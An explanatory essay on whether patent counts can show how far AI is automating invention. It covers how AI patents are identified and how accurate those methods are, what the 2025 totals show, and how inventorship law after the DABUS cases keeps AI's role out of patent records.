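# Using patent records to track how far AI is automating invention

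## What a patent records and why AI forecasters might watch it

A patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from using an invention for a limited time, normally 20 years. In exchange, the owner has to disclose how the invention works. Patent offices publish these disclosures with dates and technical classifications, and in many countries the records go back to the nineteenth century. In its *Patent Statistics Manual*, a standard handbook on the subject, the OECD (2009) put the number of new applications worldwide at more than a million a year and judged patents to be probably the most used of the few available measures of technological output.

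Economists count patents on the assumption that more patents mean more invention. If that is right, patent counts might also help show whether AI has begun to take over research and development, since more inventions should reach the patent offices if AI tools let engineers invent more. But patent counts can also rise for reasons that have little to do with inventing, and AI can cause some of those rises too.

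### The life of a patent

Suppose a chemist at a battery company finds an electrolyte that keeps working in deep cold. On 2 March 2026, the company makes its first filing, a US provisional application. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has offered this cheap first step since 1995. According to the USPTO's *Provisional Application for Patent*, the company must describe the invention in writing and name every inventor, but it need not draft formal claims, and the office does not examine the filing. The provisional lapses after 12 months and cannot be extended. A company can also skip this step and begin with a full application.

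Either way, 2 March 2026 becomes the priority date, the date of the first filing for this invention anywhere in the world. It is the date in the record closest to when the invention was made.

The company has to file a full application by 2 March 2027 to keep its priority date. The same 12-month limit applies abroad under the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty. The company can also file one international application through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and put off most national filings until 30 months after the priority date. So one electrolyte may lead to separate applications in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere. Analysts group applications and patents that cover the same invention into a patent family, and call it an international patent family if it has members in two or more jurisdictions.

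The USPTO publishes the application around 2 September 2027, 18 months after the priority date. US law requires the USPTO to keep it confidential until then, and this delay limits any forecast built on patents. US applicants can also ask the USPTO not to publish an application if they certify that they will not seek protection in a country that requires publication at 18 months.

Meanwhile, an examiner searches earlier patents and scientific papers and assesses whether the electrolyte is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled chemist, and whether industry could use it. According to the OECD, two to eight years pass between application and grant, so our company might receive its patent anywhere from 2029 to 2035. After that, the patent lapses if the company stops paying renewal fees, and a court can also revoke it.

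The published document has a fairly standard layout across countries. The description explains the invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it. The claims define, in precise legal terms, what the owner may keep others from doing. The front page lists the inventors and the applicant or owner, usually the company that employs them. Examiners add codes from a technical classification, some versions of which have more than 100,000 categories. The document also cites earlier patents and papers. Analysts often count the citations a patent receives from later patents, called forward citations, as a rough sign of its importance.

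A patent is evidence that somebody invented something, but it is poor evidence that anybody uses the invention. In a 2005 survey that the OECD cites, owners had left about 40% of the sampled patents unused, in many cases to block competitors. Patents also have no standard entry for the tools the inventors used, so a chemist who found the electrolyte by screening a model's suggestions would fill in the same fields as one who found it after ten years of lab work.

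### AI R&D automation and takeoff

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. Automation comes in degrees, from a model that proposes hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that carries out the whole sequence. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

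Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does a growing share of research. Forecasters disagree about when it starts, how fast it goes, and how to measure it. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures its speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI, but research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan, Winter and colleagues express the balance between these two effects, for a world where AI already does all AI research, as a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of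 AI, with wide uncertainty. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the feedback between better AI and faster research.

Research productivity, the inventive output per unit of research effort, is therefore close to the centre of any takeoff forecast, but outsiders have little good data on it, and this shows in the forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents a model with eight parameters. Its author built the model partly because of unease with the 33-parameter AI Futures Model, in which changing a single parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about the timelines, the risks and the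 possibility of such a loop.

The most direct evidence of how far AI is automating invention would be records of how research staff spend their time, or of how companies split their budgets between people and computing. Companies keep most of this information internal, and Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it. Patents may appeal to forecasters because they are already public and offices collect them in a broadly similar way every year.

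### A method of inventing

The economic case for looking at patents rests on an idea from a 1957 study of hybrid corn. In it, the economist Zvi Griliches described double-cross hybridisation, the technique behind the corn, as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders could use it repeatedly to make new varieties suited to different places. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019; working paper 2018) applies the idea to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

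Their argument depends on how widely a research tool applies. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for laboratory use, changed biomedical research but not aerospace. Optical lenses applied more widely, because microscopes and telescopes opened whole fields of study. Deep learning is good at classification and prediction, and many kinds of research get stuck on those tasks. If that is right, AI belongs to a rare group of technologies, including digital computing, that both spread across the economy and change how people invent.

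An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only until everyone has it, but a method of inventing has a longer effect because it lowers the cost of later innovations. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI is such a method, for instance because it can repair imperfect observations or produce a range of product designs, but they leave open how far this goes. Researchers still dispute whether generative models learn the underlying structure of what they describe, and a model without that structure could not produce a new scientific law.

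If AI is a method of inventing, researchers who use it should each produce more inventions in fields far from computer science. One could try to count these inventions in patent records.

### Invention in general and AI research are different targets

Even a perfect count of inventions would not measure how much AI is speeding up research on AI, which is what takeoff forecasters most want to know. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, chemical patenting could rise without the next AI model arriving any sooner. Atomwise, a start-up that Cockburn and colleagues describe, was developing neural networks to pick out promising drug molecules by 2015, about a decade before AI wrote a large share of any AI company's code.

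Patent records could also fail to show rapid AI progress, and methodologists worry about this less than they should. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes judging takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. On the view she labels fast takeoff, AI improves AI through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Physical technology then advances by centuries in months, weeks or even days. Someone watching patents on batteries and materials would see an ordinary, flat trend throughout the period when a warning would be useful.

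On the slow view, the loop closes only once machines also automate the physical side of AI, such as making chips and building data centres. Physical signs would then show up before AI could fully replace scientists, and some might appear in patents on chipmaking equipment or industrial robots. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, only somewhat faster research or AI that keeps research from slowing down. How useful a patent series is to forecasters therefore depends partly on which view is right, which is what they are trying to find out.

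Patents on AI itself are also an incomplete record. Cockburn and colleagues warn that key AI research may not be visible in patents and papers. A company can benefit from an improved training method without disclosing it.

### Inventions about AI, inventions made with AI, applications written with AI

Terms like "AI patenting" can mean three different things. One is an *AI patent*, which is a patent or patent application whose subject is an AI technique or a use of one. If Atomwise applied for a patent on AtomNet, its neural network for predicting whether a molecule will be biologically active, that would be an AI patent.

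Suppose AtomNet identifies a molecule that kills a crop fungus, and the company seeks a patent on the molecule. The molecule would be an *AI-assisted invention*, an invention in any field for which AI did part of the inventive work. The claims would cover a chemical, the examiner would assign chemistry codes, and the words "neural network" might not appear in the text.

In an *AI-drafted application*, a language model writes much of the text. For example, an engineer who has designed a bicycle hinge without AI might paste her notes into a language model and get back a description and a dozen claims, which her attorney tidies up and files.

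A single application can be all three, which is one reason people confuse them. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a report for the UK government, found that AI-related applications rose from 5.2% of the US total in 2014 to 20.3% in 2023. They counted applications for both the development of AI and its use in areas such as surgery, vehicles and robotics. A surgical robot with a neural network can therefore be counted even if people designed every part, while the fungicide may well be left out.

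Baily and colleagues come closer to conflating research on AI with research done using AI. They write that there is substantial suggestive evidence that generative AI is improving research performance, and the first item they offer is a USPTO index of AI patents. The index began to climb in 2018 and since 2019 has stayed 50% above its earlier level. They interpret this as a surge in research on generative AI, and note that patents on language, vision and speech rose even more. They may be right about the surge, but more research on a tool is weak evidence that it improves other research, and the overall index levelled off three years before ChatGPT appeared. Their other indicators fit the claim better. Scientists account for a far larger share of conversations with Claude than of employment, and since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research on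 their conference calls.

### Four terms behind every count

A total of patent applications is the product of four quantities:

**applications = researchers × inventions per researcher × share of inventions filed × applications per invention**

This is an identity, true by definition, with "applications per invention" taken over the inventions that somebody does file. "Researchers" means people, so any work that AI does shows up as more inventions per researcher. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. The sum is exact in logarithms and approximate for small percentage changes:

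growth in applications ≈ growth in researchers + growth in inventions per researcher + growth in share filed + growth in applications per invention

Only the number of inventions per researcher can indicate that invention is being automated. Changes in the share of inventions filed and in applications per invention are filing noise, because they come from decisions about paperwork. The table shows two ways applications in a hypothetical industry could rise from 150 to 191 in a year.

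| | Year 1 | Year 2, mostly more filing | Year 2, mostly more invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Inventions per researcher | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Share of inventions filed | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Applications per invention | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| **Applications** | **150** | **191** | **191** |

If filing drives the rise in applications, the four terms grow by 2%, 5%, 8% and 10%, which compound to a 27% increase. Researchers have become 5% more inventive in this case, compared with 25% if invention drives the rise, although the published total is the same in both.

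AI could change each of the terms. Companies might employ fewer researchers because AI does some of their tasks, or hire more because each one now achieves more. If AI is a method of inventing, inventions per researcher should rise, but that number may already be falling. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. If AI only offset this decline, inventions per researcher would stay flat.

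Patent propensity, the share of inventions for which a patent application is filed, already differs a good deal between industries. Cheap drafting would raise it, since companies could afford to file on minor inventions they once let go. The number of applications per invention can also grow without any new ideas. In electronics, companies sometimes file applications on many small variations of one invention to keep competitors away, which the OECD calls "patent flooding", and a language model can write up variations quickly. WIPO's *Counting Patent Data* covers counts of patent families and of first filings. Counting families keeps an invention from being counted again in every country where its owner files, but it does not correct for flooding, because each variation can start its own family.

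Changes in the terms can also offset each other. Suppose AI doubles inventions per researcher in the same industry, from 0.20 to 0.40, but companies cut the share of inventions they file on from 50% to 25% because they fear showing rivals what their new tools produce. With 1,000 researchers and 1.5 applications per invention, the total is still 150 applications.

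## How AI patents are identified and counted

Patent offices don't label patents as "AI", so anyone who counts AI patents has to decide which ones qualify. The count can vary almost ninefold depending on the method. In *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2023) applied four methods to the same US patents, granted between 1990 and 2019. The narrowest method identified 67,000 AI patents and the broadest 595,000. Of the 736,000 patents identified by at least one method, only 1.36% were identified by all four.

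Most counts of AI patents rely on classification codes, keyword searches, trained text classifiers or a mix of these. Any of these methods can flag patents that have little to do with AI and miss patents that do. Precision is the share of flagged patents that are AI patents, and recall is the share of all AI patents that the method flags.

### Classification codes

Examiners at the US and European patent offices sort patents with the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), whose codes get more specific as they get longer. G06N covers computer systems built on particular computational models. Within it, G06N 3 covers models inspired by biology, mostly neural networks, and G06N 20 covers machine learning.

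The simplest count includes every patent classified under G06N. It is quick, anyone can repeat it, and it does not depend on the language of the patent. But companies patent a lot of AI under other codes. According to *Inventing AI* (2026), a report by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, OpenAI's patents fall mostly under G06F 40, the code for handling human language, while one of Nvidia's main areas is image recognition, under G06V 10/82. Adding G06F 40 to the count picks up many language-model patents that would otherwise be missed, but also patents on spell-checkers.

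Patent offices also revise the codes. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, tried to reuse a set of AI searches written a few years earlier and found that the offices had replaced many of the codes in them and added new ones. A count that uses a fixed list of codes can therefore rise or fall when an office reorganises a category. Some databases show the codes a patent had when it was published and others show its current codes, so two analysts using the same list can get different counts for the same period.

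### Keyword searches

A keyword search looks for terms such as "neural network" in a patent's title, abstract or claims. It can find a patent on a crop sprayer that uses a neural network even if the examiner filed it under agriculture. It will also return patents that mention neural networks only in passing, and miss those that describe one in other words.

The number of AI patents found depends heavily on the list of search terms. In *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies*, D'Alessandro (2025) compiled 221 weighted phrases by mining the scientific literature on AI, which is more systematic than asking a few experts for terms. He also warns that any fixed scheme will lag behind a field that keeps producing new subfields. Many practitioners combine keywords with patent classification codes, as IFI CLAIMS does for generative and agentic AI.

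### Trained classifiers

A text classifier learns from examples to identify AI patents. The best-known product of this approach is the USPTO's AI Patent Dataset, which now covers 15.4 million US patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020) set out the original method in *Inventing AI*. They divided AI into eight fields (machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and AI hardware) and trained a separate model for each.

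For machine learning, for example, the team began with a *seed set*, a collection of documents that are almost certainly about the subject. They generally chose documents that three official classification systems and a commercial index all placed in the field, which produced only 959 documents.

The model also needs examples of patents that are not about machine learning, known as the *anti-seed set*. A random draw from all patents would include some AI patents, so the team first excluded those connected with the seeds: members of the same patent families, patents linked by citation, and patents with codes at least 50 times as common among the seeds as among all patents. They then followed the family and citation links outward once more. These steps removed about 532,000 of 11.7 million documents, and the team drew 15,000 anti-seeds at random from the rest.

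In training, the software turned the words of each abstract and set of claims into numbers and fed them, along with the patent's citations, into a neural network. Training adjusted the network until it could distinguish seeds from anti-seeds. The network then gave every document in the collection a score between 0 and 1, which the team treated as the probability that the document belonged to the field. A document counted as AI if any of the eight models scored it at 0.5 or higher.

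Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, used the USPTO's labelled examples to train a newer kind of model. They further trained PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text, on 80% of their sample of seeds and anti-seeds and kept 20% for testing. Chinese patent records include standard English abstracts and claims, so they could apply the same classifier to patents from both countries. The classifier identified 876,668 US AI patents granted between 1976 and 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones granted between 2010 and 2023.

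### What the test scores measure

Fang and colleagues report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall for their classifier, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the USPTO's. This gap would be a good reason to stop using the USPTO dataset if both pairs of figures described the same task.

The USPTO precision and recall figures come from Toole and colleagues' test of the original model. Patent examiners reviewed a random sample of 368 documents that were neither seeds nor anti-seeds, and judged 40 of them to be AI. The model flagged 37 documents, of which 15 were correct, so its precision was 15/37, or 40.5%, and its recall was 15/40, or 37.5%. Fang and colleagues attach these figures to the dataset released in 2023, but Pairolero and colleagues had built a new model for that dataset.

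The two tests also used different kinds of documents. Fang and colleagues tested their classifier on seeds and anti-seeds that had been left out of its training. Seeds are patents that several classification systems all label as AI, and anti-seeds are patents with no close link to the seeds, so few of the test documents were borderline. The 368 documents in the USPTO test came from outside both groups, including from the roughly half a million that the USPTO team had excluded from the anti-seeds because they were too close to AI.

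The original USPTO model also did very well on easy documents. Its machine-learning component flagged 922 of the 959 seeds and only 57 of the 15,000 anti-seeds, giving 94% precision and 96% recall. These scores overstate its performance because it had trained on the same documents, but the contrast with 40.5% shows how much measured performance depends on the choice of test.

| Method | Test documents | Precision | Recall |
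|---|---|---|---|
| Original USPTO model, all fields | 368 random documents outside the training sets | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Original USPTO model, machine learning only | Its own seeds and anti-seeds | 94% | 96% |
| WIPO's 2019 codes and keywords | The same 368 documents | 66.7% | 10.0% |
| Individual patent examiners | The same 368 documents | 34.8% | 81.6% |
| USPTO model, 2023 version | 30 documents on which the two versions disagreed | 68.2% | 78.9% |
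| 2026 classifier | Unseen seeds and anti-seeds | 97.0% | 91.3% |

Other recent classifiers also score highly on their own test sets. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (2025) reports 96.3% precision and 97.4% recall for AI patents. D'Alessandro also trained on seeds and anti-seeds, and reports F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.90.

Precision also depends on how common AI patents are in the test set. In the 2026 study, one in five test patents was about AI. Suppose a classifier catches 91% of AI patents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a batch of 10,000 patents with 2,000 about AI, it flags 1,820 correctly and 80 wrongly, for a precision of 96%. If only 500 of the 10,000 are about AI, the same classifier flags 455 correctly and 95 wrongly, and its precision falls to 83%.

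The 2026 classifier may still be better than the USPTO's. Fang and colleagues compared patents that only their classifier flagged with patents that only the USPTO's flagged. Theirs had stronger citation links to the patents both classifiers flagged and, in every field except natural language processing, shared more vocabulary with them. This is decent evidence that the new classifier is more accurate, but it does not show how accurate it is. The comparison may also favour patents at the core of AI, since a patent that applies a neural network to dentistry will mostly cite dentistry. Hand-checking a random sample of ordinary patents would measure accuracy directly.

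Even hand-checking has limits, because experts disagree about what counts as AI. In the USPTO review, two examiners read each of the 368 documents. They agreed that 31 were about AI and disagreed about 84. A fifth examiner settled the disputes and ruled that only 9 of the 84 were about AI. A more lenient examiner would have produced a much higher estimate of the true number of AI patents.

AI patents are hard to identify in large part because ordinary software, like AI, takes in data and produces a decision. The USPTO's definition of AI is also broad. The 2026 study's examples of "planning and control" include a controller that uses fuzzy logic, a decades-old technique, to manage how a computer processor is cooled.

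The USPTO team responded by training the 2023 version on harder cases. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (2024) describes how the team found these cases. A simple model selected the patents with the least certain classifications, and students with at least two years of AI research experience labelled them. After every ten labels, the model was retrained and selected a new batch. This added 1,147 borderline documents to the training data.

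The new version did better where the two versions disagreed, but they disagreed often. Of the documents published up to 2020 that at least one version flagged, 55% were flagged by only one. Pairolero and colleagues had three reviewers each check a different set of 100 documents that only the new version had flagged. The reviewers judged 39% of the 300 documents to be about AI, with individual reviewers' rates ranging from 20% to 59%.

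### Correcting a total

A poor classifier can still produce a reasonable total. The number of correctly flagged patents equals the flagged total times precision. It also equals the true total times recall. Setting the two equal gives a correction that Pairolero and colleagues use:

**true count = flagged count × precision / recall**

Suppose the original USPTO model flags 100,000 documents. At 40.5% precision, 40,500 of them are AI patents and 59,500 are not. At 37.5% recall, those 40,500 are 37.5% of all AI patents, so the true total is 40,500 / 0.375 = 108,000 and the model has missed 67,500. The false positives and the misses nearly cancel, so the true total is only about 8% above the flagged count, even though about six in ten flagged documents are misclassified.

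If we take the 2026 classifier's test scores at face value, the same correction gives 100,000 × 0.970 / 0.913, or about 106,000. The error is 6%, only slightly better than the old model's 8%. The error in a total depends on how close precision and recall are to each other, and surprisingly little on the classifier's accuracy.

These errors matter a great deal for any analysis more detailed than a total count. The 59,500 documents wrongly counted as AI patents belong to different companies, industries and regions from the 67,500 AI patents missing from the count, so no single correction factor can fix the data. A study of whether companies with more AI patents grow faster would use the wrong patents for many of its companies.

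The 8% is also uncertain because it rests on 37 flagged documents and 40 true ones. By a standard calculation, the true total could be anywhere from about a quarter below the flagged total to half above it.

The USPTO dataset includes the raw scores, so users can set their own cut-off. A higher cut-off raises precision and usually lowers recall. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, the 2023 version flags about 50% more documents a year than the original. Pairolero and colleagues suggest a cut-off of about 0.86 for a more realistic total. Counts from narrow searches need a large upward correction. WIPO's 2019 codes and keywords flagged 6 of the 368 documents, when the true number was 40.

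### How changing errors create false trends

Forecasters care more about growth than about totals. A biased count of AI patents still grows at the right rate if precision and recall stay constant, but it can show growth that never happened if they change.

Suppose companies file 10,000 AI patents every year, and a classifier always catches 80% of them, or 8,000. In the first year its precision (the share of flagged patents that are actually AI patents) is also 80%, so it flags 10,000 in total. Then lawyers start adding a stock sentence about machine learning to ordinary software patents, and precision falls to 64%. The classifier now flags 8,000 / 0.64 = 12,500 patents, a 25% increase, even though the number of AI patents filed has not changed.

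Classification errors can also hide growth. Suppose an office grants 100,000 patents a year, and a classifier catches 80% of AI patents but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 8,750 patents in a year with 5,000 AI patents, and 20,000 in a later year with 20,000 AI patents. AI patenting would have quadrupled, but the count would have grown only by a factor of about 2.3, because false alarms made up more than half of the earlier count.

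There is some direct evidence that accuracy changes over time. *PatentBERT* (2019), a study of a model that sorts patents into technical categories, found that precision and recall fell slightly as the test patents got further in time from the training patents. The effect is larger between the two versions of the USPTO dataset. The 2023 version needs a cut-off of 0.81 for the years 2000 to 2014, but 0.90 from 2017 onwards, to match the number of AI patents the original model identified at its most balanced setting. No single cut-off makes the two histories agree, so the USPTO's own models produce different estimates of how fast AI patenting grew.

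An analyst could guard against this by hand-checking a new random sample for every year and correcting each year separately. This would be expensive because reviewers would have to check thousands of documents and apply the same definition throughout.

### New words for old work

Applicants choose their own terms, which change with fashion. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) sorts generative AI patents by type of model, using titles, abstracts and claims. Patent families on "autoregressive models", which produce text or other data one piece at a time, grew from 126 in 2023 to 557 in 2025, while families on large language models grew from 881 to more than 14,100. Large language models are autoregressive, and WIPO thinks that applicants now tend to write "large language model" where they might once have written "autoregressive model". A search for only the older term would have missed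 most of the growth.

Patents on speech, voice and music fell in 2024, while companies were launching many voice products. WIPO suspects that patents on newer voice systems were counted as text patents, because these systems often run on general language models.

These shifts move patents from one part of AI to another without changing the overall total. Relabelling can also change whether a patent is counted as AI at all. A company that described its heating controller as a "statistical model" in 2015 might call much the same thing "machine learning" today, and a keyword search would count only the later patent. A text classifier could make the same mistake, since it also relies on the applicant's words. An examiner who assigns codes by technical content should be less influenced by the wording, though examiners read the same text.

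The word "agent" needs particular care now that agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, has become a separate category. The 2026 study includes among its examples a US patent from 2001 on choosing between several "intelligent agents" to perform a computer task. A keyword search for agents might well count it. Companies that have worked on such software for years also now have a commercial reason to put "agent" in their patent titles.

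I know of no good estimate of how much of the growth in AI patents is relabelling.

It is hard to measure how much relabelling affects AI patent counts because real changes in technology can affect them in the same way. Hötte and colleagues found that AI patents kept growing in recent years when they counted by keywords or by WIPO's method, but that growth slowed when they counted by the USPTO's classifier or by citations to AI research. Relabelling could produce that pattern, but so could a real move towards neural networks, which were among the techniques the keywords targeted.

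### The totals for 2025

IFI CLAIMS counts 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025. WIPO counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published that year, over twice as many.

Differences in the raw data cannot explain much of this gap, since WIPO credits IFI CLAIMS as one of its data suppliers. The difference between applications and families cannot explain it either. A family can contain several applications, so a count of families should be lower, but here it is higher.

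Dates may explain part of the gap. WIPO counts each family in the year it was first published, while IFI CLAIMS describes its applications as filed in 2025. If that is literally true, many applications from that year were still confidential when the company released its figures in July 2026, and its total will rise.

The biggest cause of the gap is probably how widely each organisation defines AI. IFI CLAIMS classes 23% of its applications, or about 48,000, as generative AI. WIPO's generative count is fairly close but lower, at 37,808 families. The whole gap therefore lies in other kinds of AI, where IFI CLAIMS has about 161,000 applications and WIPO about 397,000 families. If missing recent filings explained the gap, they would have reduced IFI CLAIMS's generative count as well.

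Broad definitions also raise counts of granted patents. Fang and colleagues' classifier identified about 231,000 AI patents granted in 2023 in the United States and China alone. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counted 107,279 worldwide in 2025.

Generative AI patenting is growing quickly. WIPO found about 14,000 generative AI patent families in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. SoftBank alone accounted for nearly 3,000 of the 2025 families. But generative AI was still only 8.7% of WIPO's AI total in 2025, up from 6.1% in 2023. Those shares imply that the total nearly doubled in two years, from roughly 230,000 families to roughly 435,000, and that generative AI accounted for only about one in nine of the added families.

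In the United States, by contrast, IFI CLAIMS reports that grants of AI patents rose steeply from 2018 to 2023 and have since fallen by about 7%, while applications have levelled off. Grants rose 11% for generative AI and 14% for agentic AI in the latest year. Agentic AI now makes up 15% of US AI applications, up from 7% in the company's previous study. The company's report and press release differ on whether a 40% rise in US agentic applications took one year or two.

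The date when growth in US AI patents stopped also depends on the method. Fang and colleagues find that AI and other patents both declined from 2020, while the USPTO index that Baily and colleagues used had already flattened in 2019. A forecaster could read either date as the start of a slowdown in AI research, or attribute both to a change in what companies choose to patent.

A perfect classifier would give an exact count of AI patents, but it would still sort them by subject rather than by how the inventions were made. In 2025, WIPO counted 766 patent families on generative AI that works with molecules, genes or proteins. These patents cover the models themselves. If one of those models proposes a new drug, all three methods could miss a patent on the drug, as they might miss the AtomNet fungicide. A patent on a new neural network also doesn't show whether a person or another AI system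 designed the network.

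## Why patents rarely show whether AI did the inventing

In the United States and nearly everywhere else, only a human can be an inventor on a patent, so a company that seeks a patent on a fungicide proposed by the AI system AtomNet has to name people as the inventors. The number of patents with AI inventors would therefore stay close to zero however much AI invented. Applicants also have no general duty to report how they used AI, and they have good reasons not to volunteer it.

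### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS and named it as the sole inventor on patent applications, including one for a food container. The USPTO refused two of his applications in April 2020, and a federal district court upheld the refusals in 2021. In 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. They did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

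Most other countries reached the same result. The European Patent Office (EPO) and China refused Thaler's applications, and the UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS, but its office does not examine whether inventions deserve patents. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2024 that Thaler could name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. German applicants may therefore mention an AI system beside the inventor's name, but they don't have to.

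These rulings are narrower than they seem. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026) point out in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* that most of the courts did not consider whether a human and an AI system could be joint inventors, or whether Thaler could have obtained his patents by naming himself as the inventor. He lost because he named an AI system instead, and few other applicants will do the same.

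### How much a person has to contribute

In February 2024 the USPTO issued its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which instructed examiners to use the *Pannu* factors, a test from a 1998 case about which members of a human team count as joint inventors. Each inventor must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice (roughly, thinking of it or making it work). The contribution must not be insignificant compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what the field already knows. The office applied the test to every claim in the patent, even when one person worked alone with an AI system.

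Someone who merely gave an AI system a problem might fail this test. Recognising that an output was useful did not necessarily make a person an inventor, and neither did owning the system. Someone who designed a prompt to draw out a particular solution might pass, and a researcher who trained a model to solve the specific problem could also qualify.

The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Its replacement, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. The *Pannu* factors now apply only to joint inventorship between humans. To qualify as the inventor, a person working alone with AI must have conceived the invention, meaning that they formed in their own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

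Suppose a chemist asks a model for a fungicide, reads the structure it returns, and knows at once how to make it. It is unclear whether she conceived the invention, because she now has a complete and specific idea in her mind but may only have learned of it, as she would if a colleague had handed her the structure. The USPTO cites an old rule that inventors may use other people's ideas and help without making those people co-inventors, which favours the chemist. But the office also requires her to have conceived the invention herself, and its guidance does not bind the courts.

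Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the change is in emphasis, since both versions rest on the same court decisions and the new director wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. If they are right, the USPTO could grant more patents on AI-assisted inventions after 2025 even if AI helped inventors no more often than before.

### What applicants must disclose about AI

Anyone involved in a US patent application must tell the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) anything they know that is material to patentability. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO said this could include evidence that an AI system, rather than the named inventor, had made the claimed contribution, but that applicants would "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship". The 2025 version of the guidance has no section on disclosure, and the office presumes that the people named are the real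 inventors.

The duty to disclose depends on what the applicant knows, so using AI does not automatically trigger it. *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (Akopyan, 2026) makes this point about conversations with AI systems. If a chatbot turns up an earlier patent on the same molecule, the applicant may have to report the patent but has no similar reason to report the chatbot. USPTO guidance from April 2024 deals with drafting. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the duty applies when an AI tool adds a version of the invention that no inventor conceived and the applicant wants to patent it.

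Other patent offices require little more. Shchetynin and colleagues report that applicants in most jurisdictions have no legal obligation to disclose how they made an invention. The EPO checks that the named inventor is human, but not that this person is the true inventor. Japan's office looks for contributors to the description and drawings as well as the claims, so applicants there may have to list more people than applicants in the United States, but they do not have to list the tools those people used.

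The most demanding rule may be an existing American one. If a USPTO examiner has a reasonable basis to doubt that the named inventors contributed enough, the examiner can require the applicant to supply information, even information that turns out not to affect the patent. But examiners will seldom have reason to doubt this if the application does not mention AI.

### What applicants gain by saying little

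Applicants can usually leave out their use of AI without hurting their application, because the description generally need not explain how the inventors arrived at the invention. *Insilico Medicine* (2025), a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, explains this for new drug compounds.

Mentioning AI could put a patent at risk. In April 2026, in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case that did not involve AI, the Federal Circuit confirmed that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner cannot correct the list. The owner wanted to add a missing inventor but could not locate the person, and the law requires notice and a hearing for everyone concerned (Crowell & Moring, *Who Invented That?*, 2026). If AI conceived a claim on its own, there is no human inventor to add. The law firm Volpe Koenig therefore argues that proving an AI system was a joint inventor would invalidate the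 patent.

The law firm Nixon Peabody expects defendants in patent cases to argue that an invention had no human inventor, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The firm warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent. If the patent's description says what an AI model proposed, defendants could use that as evidence.

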